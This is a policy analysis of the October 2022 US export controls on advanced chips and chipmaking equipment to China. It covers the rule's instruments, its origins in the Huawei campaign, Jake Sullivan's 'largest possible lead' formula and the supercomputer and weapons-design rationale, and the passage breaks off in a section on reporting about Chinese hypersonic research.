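# The military-modernization rationale for the October 2022 US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

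## What the October 2022 rule restricted and how it came about

The October 2022 rule is a US regulation that restricts exports to China of advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 7 October 2022. The Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published it on 13 October as 87 FR 62186. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the restrictions by saying that China was using such computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. The preamble describes artificial intelligence as a tool for these purposes and does not mention AI that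 would match humans in all areas or transform the economy. Officials may still have had such AI in mind, and judging whether they did depends partly on how the rule works and on the order of events that led to it.

### Licences, lists and goods made abroad

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular customer. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each item a classification number and lists the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS, and the agencies can escalate disputes through a series of committees and ultimately to the President. BIS has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, according to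 *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for most licence applications, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant provided enough justification and evidence to persuade them otherwise. This brought the licence requirement close to a ban. The main exception was for chip factories in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or in certain friendly countries. BIS promised to consider equipment for those factories case by case.

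Some controls apply to particular customers rather than particular items. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government has "reasonable cause to believe" are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation, even with goods that they could sell without one to other organisations in the same country.

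Neither instrument would cover much of the chip trade if it applied only to goods shipped from the United States, because a company may design a chip in one country and have it made in another on machines from a third. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A manufacturer in Taiwan may then need the US government's permission to ship its own chips to China. The rule reaches very widely because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, as *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out.

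### The parts of the rule

The October 2022 rule used all of these instruments at once and added controls on what Americans themselves may do. In plain words, it covered:

- Advanced chips. BIS created a new classification, 3A090, for chips above set levels of processing performance and of data transfer between chips, and a companion, 4A090, for computers that contain them. A seller needs a licence to send either to anyone in China. A new foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to such chips made elsewhere.
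- Supercomputers. Anyone who knows that certain goods will go into designing, building, running or repairing a supercomputer in China needs a licence. BIS defined a supercomputer by total computing capacity within a fixed volume of space.
- Twenty-eight Chinese organisations. BIS had put all of them on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, and now extended the controls on them to many more foreign-made goods. They include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, the chip designer Phytium, and companies that sell facial recognition or surveillance cameras, such as SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua.
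- Chipmaking equipment. BIS added certain advanced machines to the control list. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory working beyond set levels of sophistication (for logic chips, roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below). Goods for China's own makers of chipmaking equipment need a licence too.
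- Support by "US persons". American companies, citizens and green-card holders need a licence to ship, service or help to ship items that assist advanced chip production in China, even when the items themselves fall outside US export law.

The restriction on US persons was the quickest to affect individuals. Earlier controls of this type generally applied only when someone knew that the work contributed to a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that such knowledge was hard to obtain because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its military and its civilian industry and research. It therefore required a licence even when the person could not tell what the chips were for. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, observed that this put staff in China at immediate risk of breaking the rules. Many American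 executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

BIS issued these controls as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. Officials told GAO that they did so partly to prevent stockpiling. The equipment controls began on 7 October, the restrictions on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let foreign companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from the controls on advanced chips and computers.

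The chip controls cover a much larger group than the justification describes. The preamble is about weapons designers, military planners and security services, but a Chinese university or online retailer needs a licence for a 3A090 chip just as a weapons laboratory does. Any account of the rule has to explain this difference, and expectations about future AI are only one possible explanation.

BIS has changed the controls several times since. In 2023, it closed a gap that had let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, make chips for China that fell just below the thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Later changes tightened some controls and loosened others. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, provided that the applicant meets certain security requirements, according to the bureau's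 *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is newer and more powerful than the chips that prompted the first restrictions.

### From Huawei to the October rule

The method came from an earlier campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. In 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, largely over alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. Huawei went on designing chips with American software and paid foreign factories, which used American machines, to make them. In May 2020 the government closed that route by amending the foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* explains that a chip made abroad to a Huawei design on certain US equipment would now need a licence if its maker knew that it was bound for Huawei. That August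 the Commerce Department (2020) tightened the restriction again and listed another 38 Huawei affiliates. The reasons for this campaign had little to do with AI, but the 2022 rule built on its discovery that Washington could use American machinery in foreign factories to control who received their output.

BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the October 2022 rule in spring 2022. They drew on public comments from 2018 about emerging technologies and on information received in January 2022 from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy.

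The Commerce Department imposed some of the restrictions by letter to individual companies before the rule appeared. In July 2022 two American makers of chipmaking equipment, Lam Research and KLA, publicly acknowledged letters restricting sales of their tools to advanced Chinese factories, and BIS later wrote those restrictions into the October rule. Letters about AI chips followed. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100, data-centre processors widely used for AI, to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections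 to other chips, the two measures BIS later used to define 3A090. It might affect about $400 million of sales that Nvidia had expected in China. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia's smaller rival AMD had to stop sending China its top AI chip, the MI250, but could go on selling the weaker MI100.

These were "is informed" letters, which let BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a regulation. BIS rarely uses them, according to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The letters bind only their recipients, so a new competitor to Nvidia could have sold an equivalent chip freely. Lincoln Daily News' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool* (September 2022) reported that the Commerce Department planned to turn the letters into rules, which could bring such competitors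 under the same restrictions.

The government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user". That is weaker evidence of officials' thinking than it seems, because the provision behind the letter, section 744.21 of the export regulations, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to act only where it sees an unacceptable risk of such a use or user. Officials would have had to cite this risk in the letter whatever other reasons they had. Six weeks later, BIS's press release accompanying the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the chips in its recent company-specific restrictions as "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". That phrase doesn't mention military use, though the rest of the release gives many military reasons.

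On 16 September, after the letters were sent, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead, as it had aimed to do before. BIS, which issued the rule on 7 October, later told GAO that his comments were a preview of it. The administration had reportedly pressed other countries to adopt similar controls, but it went ahead without public commitments from any of them.

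OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the rule, so beliefs about AI that officials formed because of ChatGPT cannot have been a reason for it. Officials could have held similar beliefs earlier, however. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, and people who followed the field were already arguing about where such systems would lead.

### Three claims about AI

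An official could have supported the rule on the strength of any of three claims about AI, and they call for quite different evidence.

The military-use claim is that the AI armed forces already have is dangerous. It can be proved without a forecast, by showing that China's military uses AI for things like electronic warfare or autonomous vehicles and that the restricted chips help it do so. BIS wrote the preamble largely in these terms and in the present tense.

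The general-technology claim is that AI matters as electricity and the computer did, by gradually making a whole economy and its armed forces more capable. Someone who holds this view can want a wide lead in chips even if they can't name a weapon that depends on those chips.

The transformative-AI claim is that AI may soon change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. AI could be transformative without being artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task. Much of the case for expecting either soon rests on scaling laws, measured patterns in which AI models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as these inputs increase. If the curve continues,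 the number of advanced chips a country can buy today limits how capable its AI can be several years from now.

A country-wide restriction on data-centre chips fits all three claims reasonably well, so the rule's design alone cannot show which one explains it. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead sounds most like the general-technology claim, but someone who expected transformative AI could have used the same words.

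The rule's stated rationale, which officials gave in the preamble, the press release and their speeches, can differ from what a particular official privately believed or wanted. This can happen without anyone lying, because officials write regulations to fit the powers that a statute gives them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the rule, provides for controls on the activities of US persons in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. To restrict an American engineer in a Chinese chip factory under that power, BIS had to connect the factory's chips to one of those subjects, and it chose weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The connection may be sound, but its prominence in the text is poor evidence of how much it mattered to the people who wanted the rule.

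Later recollections have the opposite weakness, because they describe individual motives. An official may say years afterwards that he was thinking about powerful AI in 2022, but events since ChatGPT's release may have coloured his memory, and he was one of many participants. BIS drafted the rule, the Energy Department provided technical expertise, and officials from six other departments reviewed the text.

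## Jake Sullivan's speech: from staying a few generations ahead to the largest possible lead

Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in four sentences of a much longer speech on 16 September 2022, at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that carries on the work of an earlier government commission on AI. The passage drew attention because officials had never explained in general terms what they wanted from technology controls on China. In 2018 Congress told agencies to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed control, beyond the traditional military ones, but it didn't define national security in this wider setting. According to ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had set out a clear vision until Sullivan spoke.

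### Four sentences on export controls

In the White House text, Sullivan describes the existing policy as keeping "relative" advantages in certain key technologies. Under this approach, which he calls a "sliding scale", the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He says that today's strategic environment is different and that certain technologies, such as advanced logic chips (which carry out calculations) and advanced memory chips (which store data), are "foundational", so the country must keep as large a lead as possible.

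Each new generation of chip manufacturing typically fits more transistors into the same area of silicon. Suppose the best chips in the world belong to generation 10 and American officials, aiming to stay a few generations ahead, let China buy generation 8. Once generation 11 appears, they can release generation 9. The chips China can buy keep improving, American companies keep an export market, and the gap stays at two generations. If performance doubled with each generation, Chinese buyers would always have a quarter of the best available performance. Under Sullivan's formula of the largest possible lead, officials have no reason to release an older generation when a new one appears. A control can then stay at a fixed level while the technology advances, so China's disadvantage grows with each generation.

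Kilcrease describes the strategy behind the older policy as "run faster" in *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security*. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.) American companies sold to China and spent the revenue on research, which kept them ahead. The US armed forces also gained, because they bought commercial technology instead of building their own. Officials tried to distinguish civilian from military buyers in China and generally let civilian buyers have dual-use goods, as long as the United States was confident of staying one to two generations ahead. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) points out that the government had also refused exports that would weaken the American advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses. The old policy therefore already protected a lead, and Sullivan changed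 how large that lead was supposed to be.

Sullivan offered little support for the claim that the environment had changed. Near the end of the speech he described a competitor determined to overtake the United States in technology and willing to spend almost without limit to do it, but the four sentences on export controls don't mention China. According to Kilcrease, the US Defense Department judged in 2000 that China's arms industry was too far behind to challenge an advanced opponent "for an indefinite period of time", whereas its recent reports describe Chinese forces that pose a genuine threat at sea, in the air, in space and online. Huawei's rise in telecommunications had also shaken the belief that American companies would always stay ahead. This is good evidence that the old policy needed another look, but it would also have justified a more modest change, such as a lead of three or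 four generations.

### Why "foundational" is not enough

Sullivan didn't define "foundational". The natural meaning is that many other technologies depend on the one in question. That explains why a government would care about chips, but not how far ahead it needs to be. Mature chips are also foundational in this sense, since cars, household appliances and weapons all need them, but the October 2022 rule didn't restrict most sales of them. Under the 2018 instruction from Congress, technologies that the Commerce Department identifies as foundational become subject to control, but the label doesn't determine how strict the control must be.

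In July 2021, Sullivan told a summit on emerging technology that semiconductors "could not be more foundational" to the modern economy and to innovation, but he was arguing for the CHIPS Act, a bill to subsidise chip production in the United States. He mentioned export controls only briefly, saying that Washington and its partners should have them ready for intense technological competition, and he set no target for the US lead. Since he already considered chips that important in 2021, something else must account for the change in his position by September 2022.

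The case for the largest possible lead depends on an unstated premise that extending the lead is always worth the cost, however far ahead the United States already is. A lead is sufficient when extending it would bring little benefit. If a two-generation lead were enough to make American radars and missiles better than China's, extending it to three would reduce American companies' sales and bring the armed forces almost no benefit.

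There are several ways to defend the premise. Advantages in computing may compound, because engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. Officials may not know how large a lead is enough and want a margin in case China catches up faster than they expect. They may no longer believe they can tell civilian buyers from military ones, in which case selling freely to civilians would also supply the armed forces. Or they may think that AI will keep improving as computing power grows, so more chips would always be useful. Sullivan gave none of these reasons in the passage, and only the last depends on a forecast about AI, which could be as modest as steady improvement. Ordinary caution would therefore be enough to support his argument, although an expectation of transformative AI would support it too.

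He also left some practical assumptions unstated:

- China can't quickly replace what it can no longer buy.
- American companies can lose Chinese customers without falling behind in research.
- Suppliers in other countries will not take over the business.
- Any retaliation from Beijing will be bearable.

Each of these affects whether tighter controls would enlarge the lead at an acceptable cost, or at all.

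### AI and Russia in the rest of the speech

Sullivan organised the speech around four "pillars": investment in science and technology, scientific talent, protection of technological advantages, and alliances. Export controls fall under the third, along with investment screening, cybersecurity and intellectual property. He spent more time on new domestic programmes, including the $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research promised by the CHIPS and Science Act, which was already law. Someone who read only the export passage would think the policy focused more on denying technology to rivals than it did.

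Sullivan predicted that a few technologies would matter much more than the rest, and suggested that 80 percent of American success might depend on 20 percent of technologies. He chose three families: computing, biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and clean energy. His examples of computing were microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI. He mentioned AI in only two other places, in the name of a commission he had addressed in 2021 and in a proposal to give American researchers shared access to AI and computing infrastructure.

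In the speech, Sullivan said that advances in hardware, algorithms and large datasets were producing discoveries in virtually every scientific field, creating economic growth and driving military modernization. This is the general-technology claim in almost its plainest form. He didn't forecast what AI systems would be able to do in five or ten years, or suggest that a country with enough chips might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The omission is some evidence against a hidden AI forecast, because his hosts worked on AI and would have been receptive to one. It isn't strong evidence, since a national security adviser has good reasons not to speculate in public about a rival's future capabilities, especially with a major regulation three weeks away.

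Immediately after calling for the largest possible lead, Sullivan turned to Russia. He said that the severe technology restrictions the United States and its allies had imposed earlier in 2022 had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls can be more than preventive, and that if they are robust, durable and comprehensive, they can impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

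The Russian example supports Sullivan's argument less than its place in the speech suggests. If Russian arms makers were short of the sort of chip found in a dishwasher, they lacked ordinary components, which has little to do with a lead in the most advanced chips. Russia was also fighting a war that had united many governments against it. The case shows that a broad coalition can make an army's supply problems worse, but it is weak evidence on whether the United States could hold back China's most advanced computing in peacetime, or how large a lead it would need. It does show that by September 2022 Sullivan saw export controls as a way to weaken an opponent as well as to keep secrets from one.

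### The commission's two-generation goal

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Sullivan addressed in 2021, had recommended a smaller lead. Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise on AI and national security, and it published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposes a policy goal of "remaining two generations ahead of China" in designing and making the most advanced chips. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express, described limiting China's chip industry to two generations behind as a longstanding regulatory practice, which the proposal would have made official policy.

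The commission wanted to reach the goal mainly through chipmaking equipment. It asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to presumptively deny licences to export to China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the older "immersion" machines that can make chips at 16 nanometres and below. It was much more cautious about chips themselves, warning that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would probably do substantial damage to the American industry and might reduce overall US competitiveness. For high-end AI chips, it proposed restricting their use in mass surveillance by having American sellers certify that their products would not be used for it and keep records of sales. BIS went much further 19 months later, when it required a licence for sales to any buyer in China.

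NSCAI's draft executive order explains the restraint. Controls are meant to slow competitors' development of key technologies, "not stop them in their tracks", and officials should consider how long China would need to create a domestic alternative and at what cost. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* describes a difficult choice between giving competitors too much access and protecting technology so heavily that innovation suffers at home. By this reasoning, the harm from pursuing a larger lead can outweigh the benefit, a possibility Sullivan's wording leaves out.

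The contrast is less sharp in practice. The most advanced factories were making 5-nanometre chips in 2021, roughly three generations beyond 16 nanometres, so a full ban on immersion machines could have held China's own production further back than the stated goal required. Still, a high opinion of AI doesn't by itself lead to Sullivan's conclusion. The commission's members thought AI was one of the most powerful technologies in generations, yet they settled on a limited lead.

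The American lead combined American designs with Taiwanese factories and machines from several countries, so Washington could not extend it alone. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who helped lead the commission, said in 2021 that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware. In remarks that WestExec reproduces, he added that it was also "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind, because so much of the hardware came from Taiwan. Sullivan also said in his 2021 speech that the country had lost the ability to manufacture the most advanced chips.

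### How officials explained the formula

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, discussed the speech at a public event two weeks later, on 30 September. Brookings' *Global China* (2022) records him saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer tenable for some critical technologies and that the United States needed "to try to extend absolute advantage". He seems to have chosen "absolute" to contrast with Sullivan's "relative", and like Sullivan, he gave a different strategic environment as the reason.

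Chhabra was more informative about which technologies to restrict. He said it made no sense to control something that China could replicate overnight or that a company in another country would sell instead. The best candidates were technologies that take years of accumulated engineering expertise to reproduce. His main example was chipmaking tools, which he called some of the most exquisite machinery around. These criteria supply two of the assumptions missing from Sullivan's speech, about replacement and foreign suppliers. They help to decide where a control would work, but they don't show that the resulting lead should be as large as possible.

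AI was a minor part of Chhabra's answers. When he went through Sullivan's three families of technologies, he said that computing included AI applications "to some degree". The moderator, Chris Meserole, asked whether the CHIPS Act was about supplying consumer electronics or about staying "at the forefront of AI development for the long haul". Chhabra replied that technological leadership and secure supply chains were both critical objectives, then talked about factories and investment rules. He didn't use the question to explain the policy in terms of AI's future, although with the rule a week away he had reason to be guarded.

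After BIS released the rule, officials described it in two ways on consecutive days. On 12 October, Sullivan presented the new National Security Strategy at Georgetown University and called the restrictions "carefully tailored". He said they rested on straightforward national security concerns, and he named much the same weapons and surveillance uses as the rule's preamble. He said people had talked for years about protecting critical technologies with a "small yard, high fence", and that the administration was now doing it.

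On 13 October, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS held a public briefing. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, restated the argument of Sullivan's September speech almost phrase by phrase, from the strategic environment and the foundational chips to the end of "relative" advantages. She said the aim was now as large a lead as possible, and "that is what the measures we are implementing with this rulemaking seek to accomplish" (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). A news report in AJOT, a transport trade journal, opened with this aim. When members of a technical advisory committee asked on 2 November whether more controls on China were coming, Kendler had nothing to announce but referred them to Sullivan's speech.

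The lead was therefore part of the stated rationale, not just one adviser's rhetoric, because the agency that wrote the rule named it as the rule's purpose. Kendler then used AI as the clearest illustration of the security concerns behind the rule. She quoted the NSCAI's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" and listed present uses, from military planning to surveillance and disinformation, but didn't predict more powerful systems. When asked what parameters of AI the bureau had considered, she said the controls depend on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

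She also assured the industry that BIS had scoped the measures narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible. A government generally can't have both the largest possible lead and the smallest possible effect on trade, and the briefing didn't explain how BIS had balanced the two.

### Early criticism and the "small yard"

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the 1990s, had noticed the problem before the rule came out. In *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column on the speech for the Washington research institute CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), he complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to high-tech companies that depend on export revenue. He thought that the administration was abandoning a long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and that this could bring back Cold War controls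 and do most harm to the companies the country relies on for future innovation. He also doubted that the Russian precedent would carry over, because allies had joined the controls on Russia in a crisis and it was not clear that they would accept a longer campaign against China.

His objection about cost addresses the weakest point in Sullivan's reasoning, because controls that weaken American companies may shrink the lead they are supposed to enlarge. Later work from his own institute leaves the size of this effect in doubt. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that broad, unilateral restrictions on American toolmakers greatly accelerated Chinese efforts to stop relying on their machines. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never restricted. China came to dominate that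 industry anyway. This suggests China would probably have tried to replace American chipmaking tools even without the controls, though the controls may have made it try harder.

In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sullivan was asked how seeking the largest possible lead was compatible with a small yard and a high fence. He said that the yard is small because it holds only a set of high-end technologies with national security applications, and the fence is high because the restrictions on them are strict. China could still buy many kinds of chips for games, electronics and other commercial purposes. The goal of the largest possible lead applied to the restricted technologies, above all computing power. He tied the focus on computing power to a conviction in 2022 that AI would transform "basically everything".

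On this account, the yard is about how many technologies to restrict and the lead is about how far ahead to stay in each, so Washington could consistently restrict a few things very tightly. But Sullivan also explained the lead as a decision not to "just go one generation behind" in what Washington would sell. The old sliding scale, which kept a gap of a couple of generations, would have met that standard, so his recollection sets a weaker standard than the formula he announced in 2022.

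According to Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan told another interviewer that three things had kept the policy from going further: the risk of Chinese retaliation, the wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and the need to win support from allies, companies and a divided government. "As large as possible" therefore meant as large as these other aims allowed. That reading makes the policy more reasonable but the phrase much less informative, since a supporter of the sliding scale could also say that two generations was the largest lead those aims allowed.

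Sullivan said in the Wire China interview that the small yard was also partly meant to show Beijing restraint, so that China would be cautious about retaliating, for example by withholding rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported that he was still using the phrase in October 2024, when he said that the government was not looking to expand the yard "needlessly". Because he wanted the phrase to reassure a foreign government, it is weaker evidence of how narrow the controls were.

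Kilcrease, who broadly supports the controls, doubts that the yard in "small yard, high fence" was ever small. She says the phrase originally accompanied the one-to-two-generation lead that Sullivan gave up. She also notes that the US government itself describes the restricted technologies as fundamental to future prosperity and security. The list of restricted items may be short, but if advanced chips are as foundational as Sullivan said, restricting them affects much of what a modern economy will do with computers.

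## Supercomputers and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security named specific weapons, which Sullivan had not done when he called for the largest possible lead. It wrote that China was using advanced computing "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. American officials had been making this argument for years before anyone linked chip controls to the future of AI. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and some can manoeuvre in flight, which makes them hard to intercept.

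### What a weapons laboratory computes

A country that has stopped testing nuclear weapons can still study them by simulation. China has carried out no confirmed nuclear test since 1996, and the United States none since 1992. Physicists divide a model of the weapon into millions or billions of small cells, give each one a density, temperature, pressure and velocity, and use the laws of physics to calculate how these values change over a tiny interval of time. They repeat the calculation to follow the whole detonation, in which conventional explosives crush the plutonium, a chain reaction begins, and its energy ignites the fusion stage. The results help them judge whether an ageing warhead would still work, or whether a changed part would impair it.

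Engineers use much the same method, called computational fluid dynamics, for the air around a hypersonic vehicle. The air gets so hot that its molecules break apart, and engineers need to know how much of that heat reaches the vehicle's skin and how lift and drag change as the vehicle turns. A missile's flight path takes less computation, but analysts repeat the calculation thousands of times with slightly different winds and guidance errors to estimate accuracy. They also calculate battlefield effects, meaning what blast, heat and radiation would do to particular targets.

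Most of this work needs double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number about three. In the standard 16-bit format, adding 1 to 10,000 gives 10,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. A simulation in that format that added tiny changes to large values millions of times would lose many of those changes, and the error in each step would carry over into the next. AI developers can mostly use 16 bits or fewer, because training consists of many approximate adjustments whose errors largely average out.

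More detailed simulations require much more computation. If physicists halve the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation, they have eight times as many cells and usually have to halve the time step too, so the work grows sixteenfold. A computer ten times as fast therefore lets them reduce the width of the cells by a factor of only about 1.8.

### The listings that BIS cited

In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology, a military research university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that the university had used American processors and boards to produce the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and that both "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2 was then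 the world's fastest supercomputer and ran on two kinds of Intel chips, according to the Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*.

The notice contains no evidence for this belief. BIS also promised to consider exports to the four organisations case by case, although in the same notice it set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Officials apparently didn't yet want to cut off the Tianhe builders completely. By 2019 the university's entry also carried a presumption of denial.

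In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identifies the defence university, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as leaders of China's exascale work. BIS listed Sugon, the Wuxi institute and three chip companies connected with Sugon. It had firmer grounds than in 2015, because Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These were grounds for concern about military computing in general, but BIS didn't accuse either organisation of nuclear work.

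The third round came in April 2021 and covered the processor designer Phytium, two other chip organisations and four more national supercomputing centres. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gave a vaguer legal finding that the seven supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). This finding doesn't show which of them, if any, had a part in nuclear weapons.

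These three rounds account for 16 of the 28 organisations on which BIS tightened its controls in October 2022. In the new preamble, BIS wrote that "the types of computing facilities" at such organisations are used to design stealth technologies, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. BIS did not say there that each organisation does such work. Elsewhere in the preamble it was much less careful, and turned what officials "believed" about two machines in 2015 into an unqualified statement about what China was doing with advanced computing.

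BIS extended its reach over foreign-made goods to the 28 organisations that build and run supercomputers, but not to two laboratories that were already on the Entity List. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, had been listed since 1997, and China's largest aerodynamics centre, which works on hypersonic vehicles, since 1999. Both still fell under the country-wide controls on advanced chips and supercomputers.

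### The growth of China's arsenal

To show what was at stake, BIS quoted the April 2021 annual threat assessment from ODNI (2021), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI expected China to "at least double the size of its nuclear stockpile" over the next decade and to be able to launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. The growth forecast proved too cautious. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the US Defense Department's estimates rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 400 warheads in 2022 and more than 600 in 2024. They put the stockpile at about 620 and note that the department reported slower production in 2024.

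ODNI's assessment is good evidence that China's nuclear forces matter more than they used to, but not that computers are behind the growth, because its passage on nuclear weapons doesn't mention computing. Kristensen and colleagues list seven uncertainties that will decide how large the arsenal becomes, such as the number of missile silos, the number of warheads on each missile and the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium, but they don't list computing. They think China has enough nuclear material for perhaps 1,000 warheads by about 2030 and would have to produce more to go far beyond that. A faster computer can't supply that material, but it could help with the size and design of warheads, which they say also affect how far the stockpile can grow.

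### The legal definition of a supercomputer

BIS defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, so 100 petaflops is a tenth of the exascale level. A room ten feet high with one and a half times the floor area of a tennis court has about that volume. The volume limit presumably distinguishes a single dense machine from computers scattered through a large data centre.

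BIS's definition of a supercomputer counts 64-bit and 32-bit operations, which fits the stated concern with physical simulation. It leaves out the 16-bit operations that AI developers mostly rely on, but a cluster of AI chips still meets the definition if it has enough 64-bit or 32-bit capacity.

The threshold is harder to reconcile with the earlier listings. In 2015, Tianhe-2 had a theoretical peak of about 55 petaflops and Tianhe-1A had less than five. If Chinese physicists were using those machines for nuclear work, as BIS believed, then computers well below the 2022 threshold were already useful for it. The threshold makes more sense as an attempt to keep China from building the next generation of supercomputers than as the minimum computing power a weapons designer needs. That aim is similar to Sullivan's goal of keeping a lead.

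BIS expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year under the chip controls and only five for supercomputer projects. Applications are a poor measure of lost trade, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply. But BIS presumed denial in both cases, so the difference suggests that the supercomputer control added little to the Entity List and the chip controls.

### What reporters found

*China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, is the best public account of hypersonic work. Nakashima and Shih used company records, scientific papers and interviews with former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous, to investigate the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Mianyang. The centre has 18 wind tunnels and a PLA major general as its director. In 2016 it unveiled a petascale supercomputer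 for the aerodynamic design of hypersonic missiles and other aircraft. In papers from 2018 and 2019, its scientists named processors that Phytium designed with American software and had made in Taiwan.

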